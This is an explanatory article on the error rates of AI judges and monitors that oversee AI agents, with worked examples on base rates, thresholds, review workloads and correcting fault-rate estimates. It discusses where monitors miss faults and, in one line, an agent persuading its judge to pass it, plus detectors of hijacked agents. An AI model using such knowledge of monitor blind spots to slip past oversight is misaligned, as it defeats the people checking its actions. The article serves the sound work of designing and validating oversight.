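# Limits of AI judges as oversight: error rates, shadow mode and human validation

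## What an AI judge is and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI judge is a language model that grades or screens the work of another AI system. It applies written criteria to an item, such as an answer, a conversation or an action an AI agent is about to take, and returns a verdict. Research papers also call it an "LLM-as-a-judge", autograder, evaluator or monitor. Companies and researchers use judges mostly where an AI system produces more than people can read. A judge can object to good work or let bad work through, and the rates of these two errors determine what its operator can safely use it for.

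Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, stored either on the user's own machine (a local branch) or on a server shared with colleagues (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. A judge that checks commands before they run can flag this one as faulty or pass it. It should pass the command if the user meant to include remote branches, but flag it if the user meant only local ones, because the deletion would then destroy shared work and be hard to undo.

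### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

Suppose people examine 100 such commands and find 20 faulty, and a judge gives its own verdict on the same 100. The numbers below are invented.

| | Judge flags the command | Judge passes the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** (the user meant local branches only) | 15 true positives: the judge catches a harmful deletion | 5 false negatives: a harmful deletion slips through | 20 |
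| **Acceptable** (the user wanted the remote branches gone) | 8 false positives: the judge objects to work the user asked for | 72 true negatives: the work goes ahead | 80 |
| **Total** | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the judge flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of faulty items that the judge passes, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Many papers give its complement, recall, the share of faulty items that the judge catches, here 75%. The base rate is the share of all items that are faulty, here 20 of 100. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 15 of 23, or about 65%.

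The 8 false alarms make up 10% of the acceptable commands but 35% of the flags. These two rates are easy to confuse, and a person reviewing the flags sees the second. Precision also depends on the base rate of faults, so it falls as faults become rarer, even if the judge doesn't change.

The rows of the table come from human verdicts, called reference labels, which are of little use unless the people giving them share a standard. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes two designers rating whether a brand motto is "playful". One takes the word to mean creative language and the other bright colours. The guide therefore advises developers to measure agreement among the experts before relying on a judge.

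Either error rate can mislead on its own. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on recorded runs of AI agents. A judge built on a small model, which checked each run step by step, caught between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent had picked a wrong tool, invented an argument or skipped a precondition, but it also flagged every clean run. A step-by-step judge on a larger model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms. Anyone who looked only at the share of faulty runs caught would have thought the two judges nearly equal. A third judge, which saw only the final outcome of each run, flagged 34% of the wrong-tool runs and 33% of the clean ones, so its flags gave almost no information about whether the agent had picked a wrong tool.

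### Papers that call a pass the "positive"

In the table above, a positive is a flag. Many papers do the reverse and count a verdict of "correct", "valid" or "successful" as the positive, which swaps the two error rates. The conversion is mechanical:

| Term, where a pass is the positive | Equivalent, where a flag is the positive |
|---|---|
| True positive rate, sensitivity or recall | 100% minus the false positive rate |
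| True negative rate or specificity | 100% minus the false negative rate |
| Precision | Share of passed items that are really acceptable |

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The paper calls these the true positive and true negative rates because it counts valid feedback as a positive. If a positive is instead an objection by the judge, most of the judges had false positive rates below 4%, and false negative rates were typically above 75%.

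Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge exactly at those limits would match the human labels on about 91% of items, while one that passed everything unread would match them on 92.5%.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function J(x, c) = y, which takes an item x and a criterion c and returns a verdict y. In practice, both inputs are text in a prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the simplest design, a single prompt containing the instruction, the task and response, a scale with a description of each score, and the reply format. In the report's tests, this design usually came closer to expert grades than more elaborate ones did.

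A judge's criteria limit what it can report. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. The judge scored intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring patterns of fault, and 15 of them, such as losing track of the cart, fitted none of these categories. The judge's free-text comments often described problems with the cart or order confirmation, but it scored 113 of 114 such cases under "brand voice". The system's pass/fail gate did not use these scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while people confirmed 23 defects.

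What the operator shows the judge matters about as much. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges with and without the source material. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were around 0.2 without the source and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. But more material is not always better. Anthropic withholds the coding agent's own messages from its judge so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to pass it.

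Some judges answer yes or no. Others give a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the judge as one instrument made up of the model and its version, the prompt, the criteria, the scale, the text-generation settings and the threshold. Test results hold for that combination, and changing any part can invalidate them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. A vendor upgraded the model behind the company's factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team spent considerable time establishing that only the measurement had changed.

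### Moving the threshold

Suppose the judge reviewing branch deletions gives each command a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The middle row below repeats the results from the earlier table, and the other two rows apply different thresholds to the same scores.

| Flag at a score of | Faulty commands flagged (of 20) | Acceptable commands flagged (of 80) | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
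| 3 or more | 19 | 24 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 or more | 15 | 8 | 25% | 10% |
| 8 or more | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% |

Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, because the judge's scores stay the same. To reduce both, the operator needs a judge that is better at telling faulty items from acceptable ones, through a stronger model, clearer criteria or more relevant material.

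A panel of judges also has a threshold, which is the number of votes needed to flag an item. Jain and colleagues tried different thresholds with their 14 judges of programming feedback. Under a simple majority, the panel missed about 81% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to flag an item, it missed about 69% and flagged 4.5% of the valid feedback.

Models also lean towards one error or the other before anyone sets a threshold. Among those 14 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the smallest share of the invalid feedback, 46.5%, but flagged the largest share of the valid feedback, 16.2%. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 recorded attempts by AI agents at phone tasks, and human annotators labelled 492 as successes and 439 as failures. In the cases that nearly all the judging methods got wrong, one underlying model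 mostly rejected successful attempts, while another mostly accepted failed ones.

Testing a judge only at its default threshold therefore measures one point on a curve. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for their own two measures, which are how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter and how often it changes after an edit that should matter. One judge can look more sensitive than another at its default threshold and still perform worse across the whole curve. Their remedy is to ask the judge for a graded score and apply the threshold oneself, which also works for commercial models that expose no internal settings.

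The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a model that filters alerts about passwords and keys left in code. Suppressing the alert on a real credential can do more damage than showing a developer an unnecessary alert, so the team limited how far recall could fall and, within that limit, chose the configuration that removed the most false alarms.

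### Why operators accept the errors, and three uses of a judge

The case for AI judges is that they can grade far more than people can. Rohlfs and colleagues report that MagicSchool's judges made 2.5 million evaluations in six months. In a small pilot by Dev and colleagues, non-experts each graded 47 school essays in about five hours. At that pace, 2.5 million gradings would take one person more than 130 working years. Essays and chatbot replies differ, so this figure gives only an order of magnitude. Dev and colleagues also roughly estimate that their best judge used less than a thousandth of the time and money that these graders did, with equal or better accuracy.

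Fixed code checks are even cheaper than AI judges, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that they reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. AI judges can grade open-ended work but must be calibrated against human graders.

How much harm an error does also depends on how the verdict is used. Errors matter least when the judge is used to estimate how often faults occur, for a dashboard or to compare two models. No single verdict matters then, and the two kinds of error partly cancel. For example, the judge in the first table flags 23 commands when 20 are faulty. But how closely they cancel is a matter of luck, and the estimate can be far off. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer correct, which gives an accuracy of 100% whatever the true figure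 is.

A judge can also fill a review queue, a list of flagged items for a person to check. Each false positive then takes up a reviewer's time, and false negatives never reach the reviewer. In the example, the reviewer reads 23 commands, 8 of which are fine, and never sees 5 faulty ones. OpenAI runs a judge of this kind over its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it monitored tens of millions of agent runs in five months, and about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts that went to human teams. Many of those came from the company's deliberate tests.

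Enforcement has the most serious consequences, because the verdict itself blocks, undoes or triggers an action without a person deciding first. The 8 false positives block 8 legitimate commands, and the 5 false negatives allow 5 harmful deletions. Claude Code's auto mode, the permission system behind the branch example, works this way. A queue and enforcement may differ only in speed. OpenAI's monitor reads runs after the fact, and a faster version could check actions before they happen.

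An operator can first test whether a judge is ready for one of these uses by running it in shadow mode, where the judge evaluates live traffic and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them. The record alone shows how many items the judge would have flagged or blocked, but not which of those flags were right.

People supply the missing labels by checking a sample of items. The sample has to include some that the judge passed, because all the false negatives are among those. GitHub recommends sending doubtful and high-impact cases to reviewers and periodically sampling the high-confidence verdicts.

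An agreement target is how closely a judge must match reference labels before the operator puts it to use. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for instance, requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and then a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) within one standard deviation of the human raters' average.

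## How error rates and rarity decide what a judge can be used for

Precision, the share of flags that are right, follows from the base rate and the two error rates. Let b be the base rate, m the false negative rate (misses) and a the false positive rate (false alarms). Of all items, a share b(1 − m) consists of faults that the judge flags, and a share (1 − b)a consists of acceptable items that it flags by mistake. Therefore

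precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)a]

Suppose a company's coding agents take 100,000 actions a day and 100 of those actions are faulty. A judge with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the faulty actions. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are right. If its false positive rate were 0.1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and about 47% of its flags would be right. Catching more faults would hardly help, because a judge that missed nothing but still flagged 1% of the acceptable actions would be right in about 9% of its flags.

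The same result is easier to use as odds. Before the judge reviews an action, the odds that it is faulty are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, (1 − m)/a, which is how many times more likely the judge is to flag a faulty action than an acceptable one. Here the ratio is 90, so the odds that a flag is right are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1% a tool needs a ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be right. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 it needs a ratio of at least 999, so a judge that catches 90% of faulty actions can flag at most 0.09% of acceptable ones.

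Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were guesses, but lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduced the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%.

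### Why precision looks better in tests

Faults usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of tools that detect compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

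The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) caught 63% of failed agent runs at a false positive rate of 10%. In the test data, where 87% of runs had failed, at least 97% of its flags were right. With the same error rates, this precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. The AI judge in *StepShield* (2026) had lower error rates, catching 95.4% of rogue runs and flagging 5.6% of the others. Its precision is 60% at the test set's base rate of 8.1%, but would be about 15% if 1 run in 100 were rogue and less than 2% if 1 in 1,000 were. To account for this, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by agents, calculates precision at a stated base rate instead of the test set's own.

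A small test also cannot establish a very low false positive rate. The better step-by-step judge in *trajectory-judge* raised no false alarms on clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate reached 4%. If the true rate were 4% and 1 action in 1,000 were faulty, only about 2% of the judge's flags would be correct, even if it caught every fault. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs to test the judge on about 3,000 acceptable items and get no false alarms.

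### How review hours cap the false positive rate

If a person needs five minutes to check a flag, checking the 1,089 flags in the example takes 91 hours, a day's work for 11 people. They find 90 faults, which works out to about an hour of checking per fault. At a false positive rate of 0.1% there are 190 flags, which two people can check in a day, and the checking time falls to about 11 minutes per fault.

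An operator with a fixed staff can run the calculation backwards. Two reviewers working eight hours each can check 192 flags. Real faults take up 90 of these places, which leaves 102 for false alarms. Spread over 99,900 acceptable actions, that is a false positive rate of about 0.1%. In general, if there are N items and the staff can check R flags, the highest tolerable rate is

a = [R − Nb(1 − m)] / [N(1 − b)]

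If traffic doubles and the staff does not, real faults fill 180 of the 192 places, and the cap drops to 0.006%. AI-written code is likely to grow this way. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its volume quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly check. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that operators do set the false positive rate by their review capacity and accept whatever precision results.

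OpenAI's internal monitor evidently runs well under such a cap. The figures in SecurityBrief New Zealand work out to about seven moderate-severity alerts a day. Even if all of them were false, the false positive rate at that severity would be around 0.01% or lower. The alert count doesn't show how many faults the monitor missed.

Some judges' scores are too coarse to meet a low cap on false positives. If a judge gives its highest score to 2% of acceptable items, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 2%. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests early warnings of failure in agent runs, set its thresholds for a false alarm rate of 10%. In 25 of 48 experiments, the system raised no alerts because so many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that flagging even that level would have exceeded the 10% rate.

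The cap also has to apply to all the judges that feed one review queue combined. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a paper on fraud detection for agents that spend money, seven detectors with a 10% false positive rate each would together have sent 47% of cases to review.

A team with enough time to check every alarm may still stop checking. Axelsson believed that a security officer in that position would soon learn to ignore the alarms if most were false. A workload calculation therefore gives an upper limit on the tolerable rate of false alarms, and the practical limit may be lower.

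### When a block is worth its mistakes

For a queue, an operator can cap false alarms and catch as many faults as possible under the cap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also describes assigning a value to each correct alarm and a penalty to each false one, then choosing the threshold with the highest net value. Enforcement calls for this kind of weighing because each mistake has a direct consequence.

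Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the cost of blocking an acceptable action and M the cost of letting a faulty one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and letting the action go ahead has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > B / M

A flag justifies a block only when the odds that it is right exceed the harm of a wrong block divided by the harm of a missed fault. Doctors face the same trade-off. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) consider a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

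Under this rule, a flag that is probably wrong can still justify a block. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

The table applies the rule to the two versions of the judge from the example. The losses, measured in minutes of someone's time, are invented, and the error rates and the base rate of 1 in 1,000 are assumed to hold for each kind of action.

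| Action and effect of a block | Wrong block (B) | Missed fault (M) | B / M | Judge with 1% false positives (odds 0.09) | Judge with 0.1% false positives (odds 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a scratch file that the user can restore; the agent retries | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | Let it through | Block |
| Permanently deleting shared branches; the agent asks the user | 2 | 960 | 0.002 | Block | Block |
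| Permanently deleting shared branches; the block ends an overnight job | 480 | 960 | 0.5 | Let it through | Block |

For the scratch files, the judge with 1% false positives would save 450 minutes of repairs by blocking 90 faulty actions, but waste 1,998 minutes on 999 wrong blocks. For the branches, where a missed fault loses two working days, it would save 1,440 hours and waste 33 hours. But if every wrong block loses a night's work, the same judge would waste far more time than it saves. The fact that a fault is irreversible therefore doesn't justify blocking by itself, because the harm done by wrong blocks matters too.

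The harm from an error differs from case to case, so one threshold for all actions is usually a poor choice. In Elkan's bank example, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the amount of the transaction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm by coding agents on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is leaking a company's entire source code.

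An operator can also ask a person before deciding. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) studies filters that pass, escalate or block documents before a language model reads them. In the overnight case above, letting a flagged deletion through loses an expected 79 minutes and blocking it loses an expected 440, so a five-minute check is better than either, provided someone answers promptly and judges correctly.

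The rule needs a usable probability, and many judges do not provide one. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested a fixed break-even rule on language models that sort support requests. In seven set-ups, the models' confidence was so uninformative that the rule withheld every automatic decision. Changing a threshold also has little effect when scores bunch at the extremes. Kumar and Sahaym found that a cost-based threshold changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test settings. They also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations omitted the false positive rate at the threshold in use. That rate is needed to calculate both the workload and the cost of wrong blocks.

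### Why the same error rates suit one use and rule out another

The table compares the judge with 1% false positives to one that flags less readily, missing half the faults but flagging only 0.01% of acceptable actions. Both evaluate the same 100,000 actions, 100 of which are faulty. The last row uses the costs for deleting shared branches when the agent can ask the user.

| | Misses 10%, false positive rate 1% | Misses 50%, false positive rate 0.01% |
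|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,089 | 60 |
| Precision | 8% | 83% |
| Apparent fault rate (true rate 0.10%) | 1.09% | 0.06% |
| Review time at five minutes a flag | 91 hours | 5 hours |
| Faults missed | 10 | 50 |
| Net time saved by blocking | 1,407 hours | 800 hours |

A team with one reviewer could keep up with a queue from the cautious judge but not from the low-precision one. The low-precision judge is better for blocking deletions because it stops 40 more disasters, though it also causes 33 hours of needless questions. Neither judge gives a good raw estimate of the fault rate, but an operator who has measured their error rates can correct for them.

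Rohlfs and colleagues describe such a choice at MagicSchool. The company runs some of its judges up to five times on the same response and puts the response in the main review queue only if every run fails it. This reduces false alarms, but a faulty response stays out of the queue if even one run passes it. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for an offline queue but say it would be inappropriate for front-line moderation.

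### When the traffic changes

A change in the base rate of faults can reverse the decision to block, even if the judge stays the same. At a likelihood ratio of 90, blocking scratch-file edits is worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 226 is faulty. For the branch deletions that only prompt a question, the threshold is about 1 in 43,000. If the company switches to a more careful agent, faults may become rare enough that blocking wastes more time than it saves.

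A judge's probabilities also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting them, which amounts to multiplying the odds by the new base odds and dividing by the old. Suppose a judge's "90% likely to be faulty", or odds of 9 to 1, is accurate on a test set where half the items are faulty. In traffic where 1 item in 1,000 is faulty, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who put the original 90% into the cost rule would block far too many items.

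Elkan's adjustment assumes that only the proportions of faulty and acceptable items change, but often the kinds of item within each group change too. Abbasi and colleagues show the effect with a simple statistical detector of hijacked agents, which ranks a random hijacked session above a random acceptable one 88% of the time. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary acceptable sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", acceptable sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. If 2% of sessions are attacks, 11.7% of the sessions it flags are attacks when all the others are ordinary, and 3.9% when all the others are hard negatives.

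AI judges have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta for checking with a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of hijacked runs in one benchmark and 87% in another, but it also flagged 3.8% of acceptable runs in the first and 31.3% in the second. At an attack rate of 2%, about a third of its flags would be right on traffic like the first benchmark and about a twentieth on traffic like the second, so an average over both would not describe its performance on either.

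Operators sometimes deliberately raise the share of faulty actions among those the judge sees. If fixed rules let 90,000 obviously harmless actions through before the judge sees them, 9,900 acceptable actions and 100 faulty ones remain. A 1% false positive rate then produces 99 false alarms instead of 999, and precision rises from 8% to 48%. The gain will probably be smaller in practice, since the remaining actions are the hardest for a judge to tell apart, so the operator has to measure the false positive rate again on them.

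### When cheap false alarms make a noisy judge usable

When Claude Code's judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. According to Anthropic, a false positive therefore causes a single retry and doesn't end the session. This makes B very small in the cost rule, so a judge's flags can be worth enforcing even if most of them are wrong, as with the branch deletions that only prompt a question.

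An agent can recover from a false alarm only if it has another acceptable route or a person is there to approve the original one. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Without a user interface, it ends the process instead, so a false alarm that reaches either limit stops the rest of the job rather than just forcing a retry.

False alarms also add up over a session. If a judge wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable actions and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of blocking at least one action in a session of 50 acceptable ones. Errors are often not independent, however. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of information leaks set to flag about 5% of calls. If the flags had been independent, 69% of episodes would have had at least one, but only 59% did because flags clustered in the same episodes.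 Clustering leaves more sessions with no blocks, but makes the others more likely to reach a limit such as three blocks in a row.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the judge is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic also reported how many of those blocks were correct.

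Easy retries let an operator lower the judge's threshold and catch more faults, but in the example 10 faulty actions a day still go ahead, and some may be irreversible. Retries also don't reduce the work in a review queue, where each false alarm still takes a person's time. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

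## Estimating the true fault rate from a judge and a human-checked sample

The share of items that a judge flags is a biased estimate of the share that are faulty, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. An operator who knows how often the judge makes each error can correct for both. The correction uses two measures from medical testing. Sensitivity (Se) is another name for recall, or 1 minus the false negative rate. Specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable items that the judge passes, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

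### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If b is the base rate of faults, the flag share f is made up of caught faults and false alarms:

f = b × Se + (1 − b)(1 − Sp)

Solving for b gives the true fault rate:

b = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If 5% of items are faulty, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 3.5% of all items correctly and 9.5% by mistake, so the fault rate appears to be 13%. If 50% are faulty, it flags 35% correctly and 5% by mistake, so the rate appears to be 40%. Missed faults and false flags cancel out only when 25% of items are faulty. The share of items flagged also understates change. If a team cut its fault rate from 50% to 5%, the share flagged would fall by 27 percentage points instead of 45.

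The correction recovers the true fault rate if the error rates are right: (0.13 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.6 = 5%. But if the operator estimates specificity as 0.87 instead of 0.90, the numerator becomes 0.13 + 0.87 − 1 = 0, and the estimated fault rate falls to zero. A specificity estimate of 0.93 would nearly double the estimated fault rate, to 9.5%. Errors of this size are common in small samples. If people label 100 acceptable items, a judge with a true specificity of 0.90 will have a measured specificity of 0.87 or lower about one time in five.

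When faults are rare, an error in the judge's assumed false positive rate distorts the estimate far more than an equal error in its assumed sensitivity, because almost all items are acceptable. The false positive error has (1 − b)/b times the effect, where b is the true fault rate. That is 19 times at a fault rate of 5% and 999 times at 1 in 1,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives this ratio for a related estimator, and it also holds for this one. The judge from the previous section flagged 1.09% of actions when 0.1% were faulty. If its operator put the false positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected fault rate would be about twice the true one.

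### How uncertain the corrected figure is

In practice, an operator estimates sensitivity and specificity from items that both people and the judge have assessed, called a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set as well as from the judged traffic. They count a "correct" verdict as the positive, so their sensitivity and specificity are swapped here. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

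1.96 × √(A + B + C) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The table shows the three terms for the judge above when 5% of items are faulty, with 10,000 judged items and a calibration set of 100 faulty and 100 acceptable ones.

| Term | Source of uncertainty | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A = f(1 − f) / judged items | The judged items are only a sample of the traffic | 0.000011 |
| B = b² × Se(1 − Se) / labelled faulty items | Sensitivity is an estimate | 0.000005 |
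| C = (1 − b)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / labelled acceptable items | Specificity is an estimate | 0.000812 |

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The closer the judge is to guessing, the smaller the divisor (here 0.6) and the wider the interval. If the judge is only guessing, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the divisor is zero and the formula can't be used. In the example, the margin is 9.4 percentage points, so the interval for the fault rate runs from zero to about 14%. Judging more items would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from term C.

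The full version by Lee and colleagues adds about two imaginary flags and two imaginary passes to the judged items, and one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration group. This keeps a small sample with no errors from looking like proof of a perfect judge. The full version also shifts the interval's centre slightly and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals drawn around the uncorrected figure almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

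Lee and colleagues give an example using a judge with the same two error rates as the one above. When it passes 30% of a very large test set, they find that about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. This case needs unusually few labels because a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 passes 30% of items when every item is faulty. The estimated fault rate is therefore 100%, and the part of the interval above that is cut off. By the same formula, a true fault rate of 50% would need about 640 labels.

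An operator can get more from the same number of labels by dividing them unequally. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot set, for example 10 items of each kind, and use it to estimate the two error rates. They then set the ratio of faulty to acceptable items in the calibration set at roughly

(flag share / pass share) × √(false negative rate / false positive rate)

In the example, this gives 41 faulty and 159 acceptable items instead of 100 of each, and the margin falls from 9.4 to about 7.6 points.

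Nobody knows which items are faulty until someone has checked them. At a fault rate of 5%, people would have to check about 2,000 random items to find 100 faulty ones. Those checks would be enough to estimate the fault rate to within about 1 percentage point without the judge. An operator can avoid these checks by reusing an old calibration set or planting known faults, if the judge's error rates on them match those on live traffic.

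### When counting by hand is better

Lee and colleagues compare the precision of a corrected judge's estimate with that of counting faults directly, using the same number of human labels. A judge that is equally accurate on faulty and acceptable items never gives the more precise estimate if its accuracy is below about 85%. At 90% accuracy, it does so only when the fault rate is between about 17% and 83%.

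On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to beat direct counting. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The condition is hard to meet when faults are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is faulty and the judge misses 10% of faults, its false positive rate must be below about 0.07%. The judge with 1% false positives far exceeds this limit, so checking a random sample of actions would give a better estimate of the fault rate than correcting the share of actions it flags.

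### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample of the traffic, and the operator calculates the judge's flag share in that sample minus the fault rate people found. The operator then subtracts this difference from the judge's flag share in the rest of the traffic.

For example, suppose people check 200 random items and find 12 faulty (6%), while the judge flags 28 of the same items (14%). The judge overstates the fault rate in this sample by 8 percentage points. If it flags 13% of the remaining traffic, the estimated fault rate there is 13 − 8 = 5%. This is lower than the 6% that people found because the judge flagged slightly more of the sample than of the remaining traffic, which suggests that the sample also contained slightly more faults.

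A weak judge can make this estimate worse than the human count alone. A tuned version, called PPI++, therefore weights the judge according to how closely its verdicts follow the human ones. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 would get a weight of about a quarter at a fault rate of 5%, which moves the estimate from 6% to 5.8%. A judge whose verdicts had no relation to the truth would get a weight of zero.

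The table compares approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, when people check 200 random items and the judge assesses another 10,000.

| Method | Se 0.7, Sp 0.9; 5% faulty | Se 0.7, Sp 0.9; 50% faulty | Se 0.9, Sp 0.99; 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 3.0 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.2 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

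The order of the last three rows holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard estimator beats the tuned version.

They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49 per comparison, served as the calibration set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, so they gave almost no information. They averaged 0.35 to 0.44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned version. With that many human votes alone, the usual formula for a poll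 gives intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so these judges, some of them barely better than chance, did not reduce the amount of human labelling needed.

To get better estimates from small samples, Shen and colleagues restrict the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. On two datasets of toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimated error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where there were fewest labels.

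### When the labels come from different traffic

Prediction-powered inference relies on the checked sample having the same mix of items as the traffic. Calibration sets often have a different mix, because teams build them to study a judge's mistakes and include many faults.

Suppose half the items in a calibration set are faulty. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 40% of them, understating the fault rate by 10 points. In live traffic, where 5% of items are faulty, it flags 13%. Prediction-powered inference would add the 10 points and report 23%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 5%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues kept the test set's accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

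This makes Rogan–Gladen the safer choice when the calibration set is old or deliberately enriched, and the tuned method the better one when it is a fresh random sample. But Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the data being estimated. The detector prompt AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of acceptable runs in one benchmark and 31.3% in another, so calibrating it on one and applying the correction to the other would badly violate this assumption.

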